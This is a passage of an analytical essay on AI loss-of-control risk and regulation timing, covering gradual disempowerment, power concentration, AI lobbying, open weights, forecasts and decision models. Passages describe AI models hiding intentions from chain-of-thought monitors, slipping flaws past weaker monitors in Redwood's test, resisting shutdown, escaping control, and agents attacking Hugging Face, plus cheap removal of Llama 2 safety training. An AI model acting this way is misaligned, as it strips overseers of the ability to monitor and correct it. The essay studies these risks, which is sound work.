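The obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Safer models would not be enough either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the necessary work in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people can still meet their basic needs.

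The best evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", whose governments can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need to tax them. But in 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found that dependence on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions, which is a reason to secure people's rights before AI replaces their work. Oil states also still need human soldiers, so no country has yet tested the fourth step.

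Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which humanity loses control include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would correct them. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the technology is advanced enough to cause the predicted harm. Events in 2026 give him some support. Forty-three American cities voted to restrict data centres, and two thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

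Jedlička is probably right that people will resist losing power. They now resist with votes, wages and the ability to strike, but the last two would become less effective as AI took over more work, so resistance is more likely to succeed early.

The loss would be reversible at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which people are rich but have little influence over the economy. A government that still answered to voters could tax or limit AI to regain that influence, though it would have to accept a poorer economy and perhaps a weaker army than its rivals. In the later stage, "absolute disempowerment", people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. By then, people would have neither the money nor an army to change this.

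### Power that nobody can check

A small group might keep control of AI and use it to escape control by everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation while it has the influence to do so. The company or country could also take over an automated army through a backdoor or through instructions that insiders had hidden in the software.

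*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could develop intelligence services and cyberweapons comparable to those of states, but without the democratic checks. A government might then come to depend on a company for its most important operations, even if the company had never sought power. A deliberate coup would also become easier, because AI systems could replace most of the people it needs. If a plot requires 100 conspirators and each has a 3% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If obedient AI systems reduce the number of conspirators to five, that chance falls to about 14%.

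No company has this kind of power yet. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests governments can still put heavy pressure on a leading AI company. But AI companies and their investors already spend a lot of money to influence the people who would regulate them.

#### Lobbying and campaign spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' own filings total only $5.79 million, and attributes the gap to differences in how they account for lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according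 to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Elections cost much more. Two networks of political groups funded largely by people in the AI industry spent at least $117 million between them on the 2026 midterms:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman and other investors | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
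| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit reported | 10 of 17 |

The two networks spent the most on the congressional primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. They spent $21.3 million on it, out of $50.7 million on all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First spent more on the race than Leading the Future did, but Bores lost.

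The network that wants stricter AI rules spent more than the one that wants light regulation, although the head of one advocacy group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But a company can also gain power by funding the regulation it prefers. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it goes to elections. OpenAI's position is harder to determine. In June, it wrote that companies like it should be clear about how they advocate for their views. In September, Lehane called for mandatory rules, although Brockman had personally given $25 million that year to the network that wants light regulation. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

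The donors probably got less for their money than they hoped. Fortune (2026) found in June that AI companies were getting very little in return across 35 elections. Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

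An industry needs much less influence to block a law than to pass one. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so opponents can block most bills with 41 senators. If there is little time to set the terms for AI, opponents only have to delay regulation until that time has passed.

Spending like this is evidence that AI companies can influence the rules, as many other industries do, but not that nobody can check them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the ways of correcting concentrated power would fail. Voters have removed governments that had far more money than their opponents, courts have broken up monopolies, and dictators have fallen when soldiers refused to defend them. A ruler who could enforce his orders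 with AI systems that never refused would be much harder to remove.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the company can't take them back. If researchers later discover that the model helps people make a pathogen, the company can fix its own copy but not the others. Even if a government deleted 99% of 10,000 copies, 100 would remain, and anyone with one of them could make more.

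Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people may be able to remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. A company can also lose control of weights it hasn't published. Earlier that year, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later.

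Nobody can reverse the release, but people can still reduce the harm by fixing the software that a model knows how to attack, screening orders for dangerous DNA, and restricting access to the chips that large models need. An old model also becomes less of a threat as defenders get better ones, which is the hope behind Brockman's defenders window. Defense works better in computer security, where a company can sometimes distribute a fix in a day, than in biology, where a vaccine takes months or years.

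Open models also make it harder for one company or government to monopolise AI, so a ban on publishing weights would reduce one danger but might make a monopoly more likely. Lehane argues that rules for frontier safety should not become rules against open models, most of which compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. But he expects open models to approach today's frontier, so a policy that is safe for this year's models may not be safe for those released two years later.

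### Yann LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known sceptic of the idea that AI will take control. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, but his main objection is that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. He argues that humans seek power over each other because they evolved as social animals, whereas orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and have little interest in dominating anyone. He adds that the cleverest people don't usually run countries. In his view, a machine will have only the goals that engineers give it, and engineers can build in limits it can't override.

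He also thinks engineers will make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building it, finding the faults and improving the design. Nobody could have written good safety rules for jets before they existed. He thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world that a dangerous system would need, and that the machines people fear will therefore be designed differently from today's.

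Much of this is persuasive. Power depends on factories, weapons, money and other people's cooperation, so a brilliant person locked in a room has little of it. A superintelligence could not speed up a clinical trial or the construction of a power station just by thinking faster. These limits make a sudden takeover less likely, at least until people connect AI to more robots, weapons and bank accounts.

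But LeCun's comparison with clever people is weaker than it looks, because an AI system, unlike a brilliant physicist, could make a million copies of itself and work without sleep. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, even though no unarmed human could defeat a troop of them alone, because humans can share knowledge and work together in large numbers. AI agents can do that too. A system could also seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because more money, more computers and freedom from interference would help it achieve almost any long-term goal.

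LeCun's doubts about language models have also held up poorly. By Lehane's account, OpenAI's agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. LeCun could still be right that a superintelligence will need a new design, but AI systems don't need to understand the world as people do to break into computers or replace workers.

LeCun's comparison with jet engines is his strongest point, and also the main point of disagreement. If people can survive AI's failures and learn from them, as other industries did from theirs, trial and error should work, and strict rules now would be premature. Bostrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence would not allow a second try. LeCun's own solution also requires companies to build in limits that a machine can't override, even when a rival's less limited machine sells better.

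### Several chances to act

Most of these losses would happen in stages, which should give people several chances to respond. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by level and describes gradual emergence as most likely. At its level 5, corrective measures no longer work, but early detection could let people intervene before then.

Suppose society gets five warnings and has an even chance of responding well to each. If its responses are independent, it fails every time with a probability of only

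0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

But one cause might defeat all five responses. A model might hide its behaviour from every test, for example, or the economy might depend on it so heavily that no government dares to switch it off. If there is a 20% chance of such a common cause, the probability of failure becomes

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>) = 22.5%

Having several chances is therefore a good reason to doubt that everything depends on one law in one year, but it is less reassuring if the chances are likely to fail together. A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it, and OpenAI's staff missed several warnings in the summer of 2026.

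### AI that helps people keep control

AI might help people control it. Lehane wants OpenAI to use each generation of models to make the next one "safer, more aligned, and easier to control". AI can already read far more of another model's activity than a human could, which partly addresses Wiener's worry that machines act too quickly for people to follow.

Such oversight is useful only if people can trust the overseer. In a 2023 test, Redwood Research told GPT-4 to write code and try to slip in hidden flaws, while a weaker model, GPT-3.5, looked for suspicious code and passed a small part of it to people to check. GPT-3.5 was easier to trust because it was probably not capable of planning a deception of its own. This monitoring made it much harder for GPT-4 to get a flaw through unnoticed. But the method will become less effective if the gap in ability between the weaker and stronger models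 grows, because the weaker model may no longer understand the code it is checking.

A stronger monitor might understand the code but share the faults of the model it monitors, especially if the same company trained both in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues foresee a similar problem in government, where people might need more AI to review AI's decisions. Better oversight of models also doesn't by itself constrain a company or ruler who has full control of them. AI could extend the time people have to set the terms, but only if companies use it enough for safety work, and they have commercial reasons to use it to make the next model more capable.

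### Whether a law could bind a superintelligence

Writing the rules before AI surpasses humans, as some legislators say they must, would not make a superintelligence obey them once it had escaped human control. Laws work because people and companies fear fines, prison or the loss of a licence. An escaped superintelligence would have no reason to fear any of these, so a law passed in 2026 could not restrain it any better than one passed afterwards.

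An early law can bind the people who build an AI system, but its value depends on whether it changes how they build it. A law could forbid companies to deploy a model that resists shutdown in tests, or require hospitals and power companies to practise working without AI. It could also keep human soldiers in the chain of command and require tests for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes a model's weights. Each measure would preserve an ability that people have now and might lose. Requiring companies to publish their safety plans would do this only if someone reads the plans and can make the companies change them.

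Even a well-designed AI system could help design its successors, and they might not keep the design people gave it. The requirement would have to apply to each new generation while people could still enforce it. An early law could also entrench the leading companies, so governments need to keep the power to correct both their laws and the AI systems.

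## How much time there may be to act

A law that preserves people's control over AI has to take effect while they still have that control. Nobody can directly measure how long they will keep it. Researchers measure how well AI does particular kinds of work, and forecasters try to infer when it will do the rest. In the autumn of 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates much closer.

### The length of task that AI can finish

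The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, one of the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, roughly according to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon". When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures difficulty, and the model itself may finish much sooner than a person would.

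In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. Growth had not slowed by November, although an earlier essay, *METR Time Horizons*, forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets.

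People can't safely leave a model alone with tasks it fails half the time. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles (b = 1), a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates of these horizons are also imprecise. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 in the original data. It included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

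### Research judgement

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much. AI research also takes judgement about which experiments to run and what their results mean, and the evidence on AI systems' judgement is mixed.

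OpenAI estimates that between August and October 2026, AI agents succeeded at 69% of the communication tasks in its own research, 58% of the analytical tasks and 43% of the tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They did better at analysis than at developing software, even though code is easier for a computer to check. But analysing a result doesn't require deciding which experiment to run, and the agents still struggled with planning experiments and with research judgement.

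Models did worse on tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, models were worse than human researchers at picking the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. But people find this hard too. The researchers agreed better than chance only after discussing their judgements, according to a reply to a reader's question about *TASTE*.

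Companies can't easily train judgement into a model when only experts can tell them whether its work is useful. AI may therefore become very good at improving whatever companies can measure before it can decide what is worth measuring. That would be dangerous, because companies can measure a model's programming skill much more easily than its alignment.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agents' effort for every day of human work. This figure includes effort spent on failed attempts, so it doesn't measure output. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher, which could choose its own questions,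 by March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, has more useful figures. It estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks on their own:

| Human work the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, METR's formula gives a horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. This crude estimate suggests that the horizon on OpenAI's own work is about a tenth of the horizon on METR's tests and doubles about every five months. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code to run finished models. TechRadar reports that some work that looked complete contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

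In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do at work. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The crude estimate supports him, rising only from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October at 80% success. This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will soon do months of research unsupervised. But a company can speed up its research with unreliable agents if its staff can catch their mistakes quickly.

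METR estimated that Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast between August and October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

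Whether this acceleration continues depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each improvement in AI doubles the speed of research. If each improvement needs twice as much research as the last, progress continues at the same pace. If each needs only 1.5 times as much, each step takes three quarters as long as the one before. After a first step of 12 months, all the later steps together would take only 36 more months, unless a shortage of chips, electricity or data slowed them down. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but was not confident about this.

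### Jakub Pachocki's warning

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that internal results lead him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. He accepts that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, but he thinks AI only has to match people at enough things, not everything, to become very dangerous.

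Pachocki also worries about monitoring. OpenAI depends heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. He says this method is becoming less reliable for three reasons. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

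If Pachocki is right, people could lose the ability to tell what a model is doing well before it surpasses them at most tasks. He hopes that better monitoring methods can prevent this, but he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants companies to be required to meet safety standards before they continue. The internal results behind his forecast are not public, but he is describing the weakening of a monitoring tool that his own company relies on, which is awkward for OpenAI to admit.

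### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, has changed its forecasts several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) reported its authors' unanimous judgment that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a good deal. Until then, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

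Paul Christiano sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years, meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the US government's AI centre and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He gave this forecast in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, which Wiblin (2026) reproduces in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano compared the odds to a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to be more careful, but still considers the risk exceptionally high, with some of it in the next six to twelve months.

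The OpenAI Foundation board member quoted in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) starts his case for speed with mathematics, where he thinks AI made more progress in October than in the whole previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar month. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments, but companies are investing far more in automating it. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI completed under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and completes around 40% now.

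Christiano calls any number for the risk a subjective opinion. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds. In an interview before the lectures, covered in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he saw a real chance that within 6 to 18 months people would struggle to defeat AI systems if those systems tried to escape control. This forecast is about what AI could do, and a takeover would also require AI systems to attempt one.

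These forecasts are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI Futures Project based its November change mainly on the estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, and Christiano also cited METR's visit to Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but asks why they needed METR to confirm what the companies had been reporting for months. He puts the odds of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than even. Forecasts that moved by a year or more after one heavily redacted study could move back after the next.

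### Why AI's effects could take longer

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform society over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. They think the speed of change will depend less on the technology than on how long people and organisations take to find uses for it and change how they work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. METR's results also show that AI performs worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

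The history of electricity gives good support to the view that AI will be adopted slowly. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but steam and water still drove most American factory machinery in 1900. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took decades. A hospital with an excellent AI model likewise has to change its records, staff training and legal responsibilities before it can depend on the model.

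In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that no measure of AI has steps that each represent the same amount of improvement, the way each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. A doubling of METR's time horizon from 10 to 20 hours may reflect a larger or smaller gain in ability than a doubling from one hour to two. The steady line on METR's chart may therefore not represent steady progress in what people care about.

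Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about the economy. If people lose control by coming to depend on AI, slow adoption gives them years to notice. But it offers little protection in AI research, which happens inside a few companies that are keener to adopt AI than anyone else, or against attacks by AI agents. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents to be attacked by them. Governments also change slowly, which is a reason for them to prepare early. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policy to make society more resilient.

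### The speed of legislation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added during the negotiations. The Act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission gained enforcement powers over those models in August 2026. The process took more than five years, including two years that the law allowed for preparation.

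Legislators can move faster. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. A senator introduced a less strict one in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request, but by then banks were already visibly failing.

A bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect around the end of 2027 if it moved at California's pace, and in early 2032 if it moved at the European Union's. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

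Suppose that legislators put off a law by 18 months. If METR's horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, that is five doublings:

27 hours × 2<sup>5</sup> = 864 hours

Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, while 864 is about five months of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
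| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 86 hours | 272 hours | 864 hours |
| 5 months (crude estimate from OpenAI's own tasks) | 62 hours | 143 hours | 327 hours |
| 7 months (METR's trend for 2019–2025) | 49 hours | 89 hours | 160 hours |

The starting point matters as much. If the horizon starts at the 2.4 hours estimated for OpenAI's real research tasks and doubles every five months, it would reach about 29 hours in 18 months, roughly what METR measures in its tests today.

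Even the first row could be wrong in either direction. Growth could slow if companies run short of computing power, or if a five-month project depends mostly on judgement that AI still lacks. It could speed up if AI does more of the research. METR would also struggle to confirm a horizon of 864 hours, because it would have to pay skilled people to spend months on each test task.

None of these figures gives a date for loss of control, which also depends on what a model is trying to do, which computers and bank accounts it can reach, and whether anyone is watching. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only a badly isolated test and staff who misread the alarms, not a horizon of 864 hours. A company could bring the danger forward overnight by giving its agents access to more of its network, and a model with a much longer horizon might do no harm in a well-secured system. Better security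 and monitoring could therefore give legislators more time even if AI kept improving at its present speed.

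## Acting now or waiting for more evidence

If legislators wait to regulate AI, they will know more about it when they write the rules. But by then, AI may have become much harder to control.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know the harm, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

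One of his examples was the car. In the early 1900s, British officials thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from unpaved roads. Nobody could foresee how cars would reshape cities, and by the time people understood, too many depended on cars to give them up.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that new technologies are still changing, and that their effects appear only after people have turned them into products and used them widely. A law written in 2019, when OpenAI was holding back GPT-2, would probably have dealt with fake news articles and not with AI agents that break into other companies' servers.

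AI differs from the car because people predicted its main danger long before anyone could build it, as Turing did in 1951. Legislators have plenty of ideas about what could go wrong but no good way to find out how likely it is. Collingridge wrote that changing a technology late was expensive and difficult, but some people fear that with AI it could become impossible.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that the dilemma's implicit solution is to control technologies pre-emptively while they are young. Collingridge thought nobody could reliably predict the harm. His own remedy, which applies to laws as much as to AI, was to choose technologies and policies that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake.

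### Option value

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people should be more reluctant to make an irreversible decision, such as developing a wilderness, if they expect to learn more later. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called option value.

Suppose a government could build a dam worth $10 billion in a canyon. The untouched canyon is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18 billion, which averages $9 billion, so a government that had to decide today should build. But if it will know the canyon's value in a year, it can wait and build only if the canyon proves worthless. It would then end up with either $10 billion or $18 billion, an average of $14 billion. Waiting is worth $4 billion more than building today, minus the cost of a year's delay.

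Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. People who fear superintelligence can argue that releasing it would be hard to undo, so rules that delay it keep the choice open. People who fear bad regulation can argue that laws are hard to undo, because agencies and the companies that profit from their rules will resist repeal. Option value therefore supports whichever side is right about which would be harder to undo.

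A legislature can usually repeal a bad law, but nobody could reverse a permanent loss of control, which is a good general reason to prefer the risk of legislating early. This argument is weaker for the most drastic laws. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, and that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

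### A simple calculation

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, with four quantities:

- C is the cost of the rules.
- p is the probability that AI is dangerous enough to need them.
- q is the probability that, if AI is dangerous, people who wait lose their chance to act.
- L is the loss if that happens.

If people act now, they pay C whether or not AI is dangerous. If they wait and AI proves safe, they pay nothing. If it proves dangerous, they either lose L or still have time to adopt the rules and pay C. On average,

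cost of waiting = p(qL + (1 − q)C)

Acting now is therefore cheaper when

L/C > (1 − p(1 − q)) ÷ (pq)

With p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.93 ÷ 0.03 = 31. Rules that cost $100 billion would be worth adopting now if the possible loss were more than $3.1 trillion. Other values of p and q give very different thresholds:

| | q = 1% | q = 30% | q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 9,901 | 331 | 125 |
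| p = 10% | 901 | 31 | 12 |
| p = 50% | 101 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

If q is zero, waiting is always better, since it costs only pC. In this calculation, the only reason to act now is the chance that the opportunity will disappear.

The calculation assumes that early rules work. If they work only half the time, and people can repair failed rules at no extra cost while they still have the chance, the threshold doubles from 31 to 62. But a bad law could prevent a better one, for example by convincing the public that the problem is solved. If half of all early laws permanently blocked better ones, acting now would leave a 5% chance of the loss (0.1 × 0.5), while waiting would leave a 3% chance (0.1 × 0.3). Acting early would then be the worse choice however large the loss was.

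Waiting might also produce better rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the argument that people should put off most problems other than alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could help solve them. But even if waiting halved the cost of the rules, the threshold would rise only from 31 to 32. When p is small, the main benefit of waiting is that people will probably find they never needed the rules.

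### What each side has to believe

People who favour waiting don't have to believe that AI is safe. Take a loss of $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, and a 10% chance that AI is dangerous. Whether to act then depends on what the rules cost and how likely the chance is to disappear:

| Cost of the rules | L/C | Acting now is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1,000 | 0.9% |
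| $1 trillion | 100 | 9% |
| $10 trillion | 10 | 100% (so never) |

On these numbers, someone who opposes a cheap law has to be more than 99% sure that governments will still be able to act later. If the loss from waiting too long is $100 trillion, waiting is easy to defend when the law would hold back much of AI's economic benefit for years, which could cost $10 trillion. But extinction would be a far larger loss. If each of eight billion lives counts for only $1 million, the loss is $8,000 trillion, and even the $10 trillion law is worth adopting if q is above about 1.1%. So anyone who wants to wait despite a real risk of extinction must either think that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous or be confident that governments will still be able to act later.

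Narayanan and Kapoor have grounds for both beliefs because they reject the idea of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species and expect society to adopt AI slowly. Christiano's estimate in September of a 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years suggests the opposite. If that were the risk without new rules, pq would be 0.15 and the threshold would be less than 7.

Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still want rules now. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* calls the argument that AI will cause human extinction vague, but argues that AI-assisted hacking, surveillance and weapons research should prompt regulation. The calculation leaves out harm that AI does while legislators wait. If q is zero and p is 10%, early rules are still worth adopting if, in the cases where AI proves dangerous, they would prevent harm worth more than nine times their cost.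 For cyberattacks, which AI agents have already carried out, p is close to 100%. Legislators will need rules against those anyway, so they gain little by waiting to learn whether the danger is real.

Legislators can also adopt a cheaper measure that gives them more time to act, instead of choosing between full rules and none. If L is 20 times C, which is below the threshold of 31, acting now costs C and waiting costs 0.67C. A measure that reduced q from 30% to 10% would lower the cost of waiting to 0.29C, so it would be worth up to 0.38C. Winter and Bullock make a general case for such measures in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should strongly support keeping options open. Wiblin explains that Christiano wants companies to slow down now for a similar reason, because the world doesn't yet have the security and governance it would need to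 slow down later.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the simple calculation, people learn whether AI is dangerous simply by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this learning in more detail. In the model, a new technology makes many industries more productive, but people might misuse it and cause a disaster, after which some industries can't return to the old technology. Society becomes less worried as time passes without a disaster.

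Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause a disaster in 20% of years. Five years without a disaster would reduce the chance that it is dangerous to about 25%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in the technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity. Companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage. A tax on AI combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries might work best, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

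In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans disputes the assumption about learning, arguing that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. Delay then postpones the discovery as well as the harm, so he concludes that faster adoption is generally better, especially if people can reverse it.

Gans's assumption suits most uses of AI. A hospital will learn more about a diagnostic tool's mistakes from a year of careful use than from a year of discussion, and it can stop using the tool. His argument is much weaker for a system that people might be unable to switch off. But Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning also has a problem with such a system. A dangerous model might behave well until it could escape control, so years without incident would not show that it was safe.

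People can also learn from using an algorithm before its general release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommend that a regulator first decide whether developers may release an algorithm at once or must try it in a sandbox, a restricted setting where it can do little harm. The regulator then uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. They find this is better than taxing developers for the harm they cause, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what developers really expect.

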